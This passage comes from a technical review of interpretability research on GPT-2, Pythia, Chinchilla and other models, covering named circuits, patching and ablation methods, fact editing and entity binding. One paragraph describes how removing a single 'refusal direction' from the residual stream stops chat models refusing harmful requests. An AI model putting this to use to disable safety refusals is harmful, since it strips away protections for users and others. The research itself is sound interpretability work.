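| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal is enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing the token signal only halves the logit difference. The two effects roughly add up. The formula

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ works the same way for the token signal, with 0 for a random name.

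The token signal presumably comes from the stream at the second "John", which already contains that name. Some other head must bring the position signal there, because the S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John". Wang and colleagues patched into the values of the S-inhibition heads and found two groups of heads. *Duplicate-token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", with help from *previous-token heads*, which work as they do in the two-layer models described earlier.

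Patching altered position information into the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching it into the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of the effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore seem to supply the position signal and very little of the token signal.

Wang and colleagues also tested the early heads on a sequence of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest scores for attending to the previous token. The two main induction heads were among the top five for induction, and two of the duplicate-token heads were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. These results make it less likely that the heads' roles are specific to the templates. But induction heads normally raise the logit of the next word in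 a repeated pattern, whereas here their output causes later heads to avoid attending to certain positions. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how this works, and they skipped some checks on both groups for lack of time.

### What the position signal contains

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to mostly encode the distance between the two occurrences of the subject. Adding text to the start of the sentence made no difference, which ruled out absolute position, but they left open exactly what the signal encodes.

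Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers, then removed features one at a time in layer 5, which contains several of the induction heads. Removing any of three features made a noticeable difference. All three were active on repeated names, and which one was active seemed to depend on whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and".

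They then tested this idea without the autoencoders. They patched in the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from a sentence with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences of the subject, but with the subject on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing those outputs counts as 0%. Patching from a sentence that differed only in having "alongside" in place of "and" preserved 43%. The model therefore depends heavily on the word "and" and little on the distance between the two occurrences. The 43% that survived suggests that "and" is not the only cue.

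### Backup heads

Each class in the circuit has several heads that do much the same thing. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the model should fail without these heads if they produce the answer.

Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads were now copying the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues picked the eight strongest and called them *backup name movers*. In the undamaged model, four of these heads behave like weaker name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to the subject. The cut-off of eight was arbitrary, though the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

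Backup heads are a serious problem for ablation. A researcher who only removed heads and measured the drop in performance would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, even though they normally do most of the copying.

Wang and colleagues suspected that *dropout* was responsible. This is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages it not to depend on any one part. Later research points to several causes:

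- The negative name movers account for 39% of the compensation, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression*. These heads lower the logit of a word that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared in the prompt, so with the name movers gone they have less to lower.
- The backup heads work differently. McDougall and colleagues found that they attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers stop.
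- The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything that is left, including other heads' support for the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this with a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where rescaling was the only thing that could have compensated.

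McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it might have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

The full circuit looks like this, with positions from the example sentence:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Copy the identity of the word before |
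| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Find the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Find the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Lower the logits of names |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Copy "Mary" if the name movers can't |

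### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues define their three tests using $F(C)$, the average logit difference when the heads in $C$ work normally and mean ablation replaces all other heads. For the whole model $M$, $F(M)$ is 3.56. We write $C \setminus K$ for the circuit without the heads in $K$.

- The circuit is *faithful* if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- It is *complete* if $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$, the incompleteness score, is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit.
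- It is *minimal* if every head $v$ in the circuit makes a real difference in some situation. For each $v$, there must be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The gap for faithfulness was 0.46, so the 26 heads reach 87% of the model's logit difference.

To see why this isn't enough, suppose a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either of them works. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure full performance, so $C_1$ passes the first test. If we then remove $K = C_1$ from both the circuit and the model, nothing is left of the circuit, so its logit difference is 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores as well as before. The incompleteness score is as large as it can reasonably be, because the explanation omits $C_2$.

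In GPT-2 small, a circuit can match the model's performance and still lack important heads. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But when they removed random sets of heads, or a whole class such as the name movers, from both the model and the naive circuit, the model did much better. The full circuit stayed close to the model on these tests.

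A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues also ran a greedy search, which builds a set one head at a time to maximise the incompleteness score. For the full circuit, it found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (This matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence.) The naive circuit's worst scores were similar. One of the sets found for the full circuit contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets, but such a large score means that heads outside the circuit matter a great deal once the heads in the set are removed.

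Every head passed the minimality test, some only narrowly. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 reduced the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing the backup head 9.0, in the case where this had the largest effect, reduced the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

The results also depend on how researchers ablate the heads outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out. This leaves every connection among the 26 heads in place, including those outside the circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested the circuit using a normalised logit difference. The circuit reached 96% of the model's performance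 with mean ablation, but 64% when the replacement values came from individual three-name sentences.

### A prediction from the circuit

If the model picks the right name because that name isn't repeated, repeating it should cause more mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary the drink. As a control, they inserted a similar sentence about John instead.

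| Prompts | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the indirect object | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence alone does not hurt the model's performance. The prediction was correct, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

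Both names occur more than once in these sentences, so the three-step rule would discard both. Yet the model still preferred the right name more than three quarters of the time, so the rule at best approximates what the model does. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover.

### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit consists entirely of attention heads. Wang and colleagues concentrated on these because only attention can move information between positions, and they left every MLP layer running in their tests. The 87% is therefore the performance of the 26 heads together with all twelve MLP layers.

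Those layers do matter. Removing the first one made the model prefer the wrong name. Removing any one of the other eleven had little effect, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Their contribution is unknown. They might transform the names into a form that the heads can use, or they might perform part of the computation attributed to the heads.

The account also doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". This is a large gap, because the rest of the mechanism depends on those heads attending to the right word.

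It's also unclear how much of the circuit exists in other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the logits. Some of these didn't attend to either name, so the larger model may do something more complicated.

### One circuit or several?

Wang and colleagues averaged their measurements over many sentences, which produces a single circuit even if the model handles some sentences differently from others. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt.

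Their method starts with the heads that directly affect the answer. For each one, it splits the residual stream into contributions from earlier parts of the model and looks for a small set that the head needs in order to attend where it does. It then repeats this for the heads that made those contributions. The method takes a single run of the model and needs no second sentence to patch from.

When Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by similarity, those from GPT-2 small split cleanly between ABBA and BABA prompts, and the wording of the template made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many small groups according to wording. So the prompt changes that affect the mechanism can differ even between two small language models.

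In GPT-2 small, many of the same connections appear for both BABA and ABBA prompts, but name mover 9.9 receives very different input. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes the same feature at "to". Because the features match, 9.9 attends to "Kelly" and copies it. In ABBA prompts the right name comes first, so this feature can't identify it, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

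This fits well with Kissane and colleagues' finding, since a name's position relative to "and" also distinguishes the first item in a pair from the second. But the descriptions of these features are less certain than the split between the two groups. A language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that fitted better than chance in a statistical test. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. Their method also can't explain why an MLP layer produces a signal, so much of the earlier gap remains.

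The original circuit's high faithfulness score is not evidence against there being two mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks and found that a single circuit could combine both mechanisms and still score well on each task. Wang and colleagues may have found mostly the right heads for both name orders but missed how differently some of those heads work in each order.

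### When the model gets it wrong

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in a little under 1% of these sentences, too few to affect an average much. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the circuit's and the model's choices sentence by sentence. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 85%. The circuit is therefore a good account of how the model succeeds but explains little about its errors.

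They then searched for heads to add back at particular positions. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on new sentences, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of errors. Biasing the circuit's output towards the subject reproduced 20.4%, so a general bias towards the wrong name doesn't fully explain the improvement.

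Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 errors that the additions had recovered and found two causes:

- Information about the object changes the S-inhibition heads' output. Patching this changed output into the name movers' queries was enough to reproduce 120 of the errors. When the researchers replaced what the added heads copied from the object's position, say "bone", with what they would have copied from "snack", the right name won on 107 of the 137 sentences.
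- Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the right name, and with it the key that the name movers use to find it. Patching in these keys alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

The second cause involves the keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside as unlikely to matter. The feature that marks "Kelly" as the second of a pair also acts through the keys, so their account seems to have missed something even on sentences that the model gets right. The first cause is stranger, because the object being given has no bearing on who receives it. Zhang and colleagues do not know why a word like "bone" makes the model choose the wrong person.

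## Other behaviours explained by intervening on heads and layers

Researchers have used patching, ablation and related interventions to explain several other behaviours of pretrained models. The table lists the best-known ones, along with two from earlier sections for comparison.

| Behaviour | Model | Mechanism | Method | How much it accounts for | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | GPT-2 small (124M parameters) | Heads copy the name that isn't repeated | Path patching, mean ablation | Circuit reaches 87% of the logit difference | 2022 |
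| Short arithmetic problems | Llama3-8B | Many neurons each match a simple pattern in the numbers | Patching, neuron ablation | Circuit keeps 96% of performance | 2024 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | Heads carry the start year, MLP layers favour later ones | Path patching | Circuit keeps about 89% of performance | 2023 |
| Recalling a fact, in stages | GPT-2 XL (1.5B), GPT-J (6B) | MLP layers gather facts about the subject, heads pick one out | Blocking attention, zero ablation | Attention layers produce the answer in 68% of queries (GPT-2 XL) | 2023 |
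| Recalling a fact, by addition | Pythia-2.8B | Separate parts each add some support for the answer | Splitting the logits by part | No overall figure | 2024 |
| Choosing an answer letter | Chinchilla (70B) | Heads find the right answer's letter and copy it | Splitting the logits, patching | 45 parts supply 80% of the positive direct effect | 2023 |
| Matching items to entities | Nine models | Position, the paired word and a direct pointer work together | Interventions, simplified causal model | 95% agreement with the models' predictions | 2025 |
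| Suppressing a copied word | GPT-2 small | One head lowers words that earlier layers copied | Ablation, analysis of weights | 77% of the head's effect | 2023 |
| Continuing an ordered series | Models from 31M to 12B | Heads turn a token into its successor | Analysis of weights, ablation | No overall figure | 2023 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 13 chat models, up to 72B | One direction in the residual stream controls refusal | Removing and adding the direction | Controls refusal in all 13 models | 2024 |

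The percentages aren't comparable because the 87% is a share of a logit difference, the 68% is a share of queries, and the 95% measures how well a simplified model predicts the real one. None of them measures how much of the mechanism researchers understand.

### Choosing a later year

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with two digits above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested this on 10,000 sentences with different nouns and start years. They scored the model by adding up the probabilities of the valid years and subtracting those of the invalid ones:

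$$\sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

Here $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit year $y$. The model scored 81.7%, where 100% would mean that it only predicted valid years.

To find the circuit, they used path patching with a second version of each sentence in which the start year ended in 01. Both 20 and 40 come after 01, so a part that receives "1701" should not favour 40 over 20, and patching it shows whether the model used that part to rule out early years. The circuit contains seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11).

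The heads attend from the last position to "32" and copy it. When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, the start year had the highest score, so the heads alone would make the model repeat 32. The MLP layers do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year. Layer 11 raises the logits of only about the first 50 of those years, which in effect limits the length of the war the model predicts. Layer 8 affects the prediction mainly through layers 9, 10 and 11.

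Hanna and colleagues then ran the model with the original sentence entering only through the circuit's connections, while everything else received the 01 version. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they did the reverse, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model preferred invalid years. This test is more demanding than the one Wang and colleagues used for indirect objects, because it checks the connections as well as the parts.

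The comparison in layer 10 requires more than one neuron, because each neuron always raises and lowers the same logits, varying only the amount, while the correct years depend on the start year. Added together, the ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons produce a rough version of the right pattern. Nikankin and colleagues later found something similar for arithmetic.

It is still unclear how the neurons come to respond to the right start years. Hanna and colleagues plotted the vectors that enter the MLP layers and found them arranged in order of start year. This ordering may have little to do with how the model compares years, because removing the dimensions of the plot hardly changed the model's performance. Removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could read from the heads' outputs reduced the score only to 64.7%. Patching gives better support for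 the helix in GPT-J.

The circuit also works on some prompts it wasn't derived from. It recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences of the form "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a sentence about the price range of a luxury good. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when Hanna and colleagues added another MLP layer and two more heads.

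Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small wrongly predicts years after 1732, using the same circuit as when a later year is correct. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it wrongly repeats 32 and uses different parts of the model. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and a general grasp of numbers. The MLP layers might just have memorised which years come after each start year, with the attention heads looking up the right entry.

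### Recalling facts

The prompts in the addition and year-comparison tasks contain all the information the model needs. But to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model has to retrieve "Seattle" from its weights.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL stores such facts. Their method, causal tracing, is the noise-based form of activation patching mentioned earlier. Across 1,000 facts, adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from MLP layers. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with at most 1.6 for attention outputs.

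"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) concludes that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when they process the last token of its name, and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. The paper tests this by editing one of the MLP layers to try to change individual facts.

Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a memory. Its input is a *key* $k_*$ that identifies the subject, and its output is a *value* that contains what the model recalls. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then replace $W$ with

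$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $W'k_* = v_*$, so the key for the Space Needle now retrieves Paris. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the edit uses it to change other memories as little as possible. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

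Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this success doesn't prove the fact was stored in the edited layer. They found that edits also succeed in layers other than those that causal tracing identifies, and that tracing results didn't help in choosing the best layer to edit. One possible reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at any of many layers can insert "Paris" and outweigh "Seattle" without changing the place where the model retrieves "Seattle". Causal tracing may still show which states carry a fact during a run, even if it doesn't show where best to edit that fact.

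Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, took this mismatch as a reason to study how facts reach the output. They used about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly. For "Beats Music is owned by", the answer is "Apple". Their main tool was to block attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, across several neighbouring layers at a time. They describe three stages:

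1. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the stream at its last token, here "Music". Geva and colleagues converted this stream into its 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the later layers. Switching off early MLP layers reduced it by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.
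2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position take the requested fact from the subject. Blocking attention to the subject there lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The third stage has to select the answer from many candidates, because just before it the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's stream supported. For 68.2% of queries, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer of GPT-2 XL. The figure for MLP layers was 31.3%, and many of the queries were the same. By these figures, no single layer's output had the answer as its top token in at least a fifth of queries. In about 30% of the cases where an attention layer did produce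 the answer, Geva and colleagues could read the link between subject and answer directly from a head's weights. So some factual knowledge appears to be in the attention heads, which Meng and colleagues had mainly credited with copying.

A fact could also emerge from several weak contributions, none of which is enough alone. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that this is the usual case. They studied Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each head, they calculated how much it directly added to the logits of "Italy" and of other tokens. They also split each head's contribution according to the words it attended to. This revealed four kinds of contribution:

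- *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and raise things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- *Relation heads* attend to "country of" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
- *Mixed heads* attend to both.
- MLP layers at the last position also raise many countries.

"Italy" scores highest because it is both a country and connected with the Colosseum. Consistent with this, "Albania" comes second, presumably only because it is a country, and "Rome" comes third. Some subject heads contribute even when the prompt asks about something else. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".

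Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that has to recognise multiples of 6. It could add 1 point for even numbers and 1 point for multiples of 3, then subtract 1.5 from every number's score. The number 12 scores 0.5, while 4 and 9 each score −0.5 and 7 scores −1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although no part of the model tests for them.

They suggest that this mechanism also helps explain the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learned "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. The heads that extract facts work only from the subject to its attributes, so training on "A is B" doesn't strengthen the reverse path. They describe this evidence as indirect.

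The additive account is compatible with the three stages, since both begin with a subject representation full of facts, but it changes the last stage. Some heads supply facts regardless of the question, instead of always using the relation to find the right one, and the answer is selected by adding the heads' contributions together. Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each of the four contributions matters, and they admit that their boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary. For example, they defined a subject head as one whose contribution from the subject's words is on average more than ten times its contribution from the relation's words.

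Most of this evidence comes from the GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia models, which have similar designs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers are again important in GPT-based models, but that attention matters more than MLP layers in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The relative importance of MLP layers and attention heads may therefore depend on the model family.

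### Finding the letter of the right answer

By 2023 most circuit research was still on small models, and it wasn't clear whether the same tools would work on large ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tried them on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. The task was answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Each prompt lists four options labelled A to D and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

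To answer, a model has to know which option is right and then find its letter. The second step is surprisingly hard for smaller models:

| Model size | Accuracy when choosing the letter | Accuracy when scoring the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model has slightly more knowledge than its letter answers show. Lieberum and colleagues also tested models on questions that need no knowledge, such as which option matches a given word, and only the 70B model did better than chance. They decided to explain only the step from the correct option to its letter.

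They first calculated how much each head and MLP layer directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the average logit of the four answer letters. Of more than 5,000 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they patched the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the question the outputs came from.

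The most interesting of these parts, the *correct letter heads*, attend at the last position to the label of the right option and copy it to the output. They rely on earlier heads, called *content gatherers*, which attend to the text of the right option and pass on information about which option it is. Lieberum and colleagues call their evidence for this earlier step preliminary. Other heads among the 45 attend to one fixed letter or spread their attention over all four, and most of the MLP layers favour one or two letters. The model therefore seems to combine a general method with several narrower ones.

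When the third option is right, a correct letter head might identify it by its position in the list or by the letter C. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions each and found that the heads worked just as well on ordinary questions. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron in this space, and the query pointed roughly towards the key for the correct letter.

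They then changed the prompts to see what these three dimensions encode. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introductory sentence made little difference, so the heads don't depend on the exact format. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads contributed almost nothing. The heads therefore seem to use both the position in the list and the identity of the letters. Lieberum and colleagues wrote short pseudocode for the heads, in which a head finds the number of the right item and copies the label at that position. They say this is only a first approximation, and it would not reliably predict what happens with the labels 1, 2, C and D.

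The study leaves much of the behaviour unexplained, including how Chinchilla identifies the correct option, which is what MMLU is supposed to measure. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the two parts with the largest direct effects, the total effects were much smaller. They suspect that later layers weaken logits that are too strong, but did not test this. The tools can therefore be run on a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, but the explanation they produced is less complete.

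### Keeping track of which item belongs to which entity

Many prompts require a model to track which items belong where. Suppose a prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ends with "Box D contains the". To predict the correct next word, "key", the model has to *bind* each item to its box and later retrieve the item bound to box D.

Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared a base model with versions that developers had trained further, including on mathematics. The further training made the models much better at entity tracking, but largely the same circuit did the task in all of them, by tracking the position of the right entity. When Prakash and colleagues ran the base model's circuit inside the trained versions, it did better than the whole base model. They attribute most of the improvement to better handling of position information.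 This is some evidence that a circuit found in a base model can still apply after further training, at least for one task.

Position works well for short lists, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it becomes unreliable in the middle of longer ones. They studied nine models on ten binding tasks. Suppose that a prompt lists what several people love, including "Ann loves pie", and then asks who loves pie. They found three ways in which models retrieve "Ann":

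- A *positional* mechanism retrieves the name according to where it comes in the list.
- A *lexical* mechanism uses the word bound to it, "pie".
- A *reflexive* mechanism follows a direct pointer to "Ann" itself.

The models combined the three mechanisms in a consistent pattern, in which the other two compensated for the weakness of the positional mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a simplified causal model of this combination, and its next-token predictions agreed 95% with those of the language models. Earlier studies had found strong evidence for the positional mechanism alone, but they used short lists, where position is most reliable.

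Evidence from 2026 also suggests that one circuit isn't enough for this task. Rai and colleagues made 17 versions of the box task and searched for a separate circuit for each. They then tested whether each circuit also worked on related versions, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In 28 of 101 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on both versions. In most of the other pairs, only one circuit worked on both.

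In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions also shared more connections than circuits for distant ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the model relies on different mechanisms in different parts of a list. However, two circuits can contain different heads that perform the same function, so the comparison alone doesn't show which mechanisms are involved.

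Binding also matters for stories about what people believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct on short stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They found that the model marks characters, objects and states by their order of appearance, then "looks back" to these markers to retrieve what a given character believes. The theory-of-mind scores discussed earlier couldn't provide this kind of internal evidence. The stories were simple, though, and the model might handle a novel or a real conversation differently.

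### Copy suppression, successor heads and refusal

Some studies start from a single part of the model or a single direction instead of a task. The best-explained example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers from the indirect-object circuit. McDougall and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, this head mainly does the *copy suppression* described earlier. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. Their account explains 76.9% of the head's effect. It also gives the negative name movers a function outside the indirect-object task, where they seemed only to hurt performance.

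*Successor heads* map an item in an ordered series to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "2" to "3". In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues found them in several model families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The heads partly rely on features that represent a number's remainder after division by 10, much like the circle that repeats every 10 units in the helix for addition.

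In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open chat models. For each model, they computed a single direction by taking the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the residual stream made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it doesn't explain how a model recognises that a request is harmful, since that happens before the direction becomes active.

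A mechanism that appears in many models may use different heads in each. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for induction circuits in models from 51 million to 7 billion parameters and found a group of three to six heads in each. Removing this group did much more damage than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. Xu also trained the smallest model six times from different random starting points, on simple stories with an added task, recalling a code word. All six versions learned the task, but with different heads. In one version, removing four heads reduced accuracy from about 96% to about 20%. The evidence is weaker for the three largest models, which scored 1% to 5% on the artificial test sequences before Xu removed any heads.

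### What the explained tasks have in common

Most of these tasks have short prompts and one-token answers. It is easy to write a similar prompt with a different answer, and the model usually answers correctly. The methods work best under these conditions. A short prompt has few positions to test, a one-token answer lets researchers describe the behaviour with a few logits, and the similar prompt supplies the values for patching. If the model were often wrong, there would be little correct behaviour to trace.

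Researchers choose their examples to get a clear result. Hanna and colleagues left out years that GPT-2 encodes as one token, such as 1700. Chughtai and colleagues avoided prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", because both "Paris" and "France" are correct. Geva and colleagues kept only the queries that the model answered correctly, and Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well. These choices are sensible, but they make the explained behaviours a poor sample of what language models do.

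We can't tell from the table what proportion of behaviours researchers could explain this way, because it lists only successes and there is no record of how many other tasks people tried and gave up on.

The contrasting prompt also narrows what each study explains. The Chinchilla study measures each letter against the other three, so it leaves out the parts that make the model answer with a letter at all. The indirect-object circuit similarly leaves out the parts that make the model answer with a name.

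Another gap is that studies keeping only correct answers can't explain mistakes. The misfiring year circuit is an exception, which Hanna and colleagues found only because they tried prompts outside their original template. Someone deciding whether to trust a model would probably learn more from its errors than from its correct answers.

It is also unclear how to apply these methods to longer answers. If a user asks an assistant where to eat, many different three-paragraph replies would be acceptable, and no single logit difference captures the recommendation. Each word the model writes also becomes part of the input for the next one. A researcher could use patching to study the choice between two restaurant names at one point in the reply, but that would not explain what determined the comparisons in the reply or where it ended.

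Researchers picked tasks that seemed likely to have simple mechanisms, yet factual recall and entity binding both turned out to involve several mechanisms at once. This suggests that the mechanisms for harder tasks are unlikely to be simpler. Copy suppression is the main reason for more optimism, because McDougall and colleagues tested their account on ordinary text instead of prompts built from a template. But their account covers only one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

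## Tracing learned features in production models

Most of the explanations so far are about attention heads and MLP layers, which are large units. An MLP layer takes part in almost everything a model does, so we can know that layer 10 of GPT-2 small matters for comparing years without knowing which of its many signals the comparison uses. Individual neurons are smaller, but many respond to several unrelated things.

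Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used learned features as the units instead. Their method traces how the features active on one prompt lead to the model's next word. They work at Anthropic, so they could try it on a model that people were using. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant model that the company released in October 2024.

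### Building an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point, but not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. A *transcoder* learns to predict the layer's output from its input, using a few active features at a time from a very large dictionary.

Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. It predicts the output of MLP layer $\ell$ as

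$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

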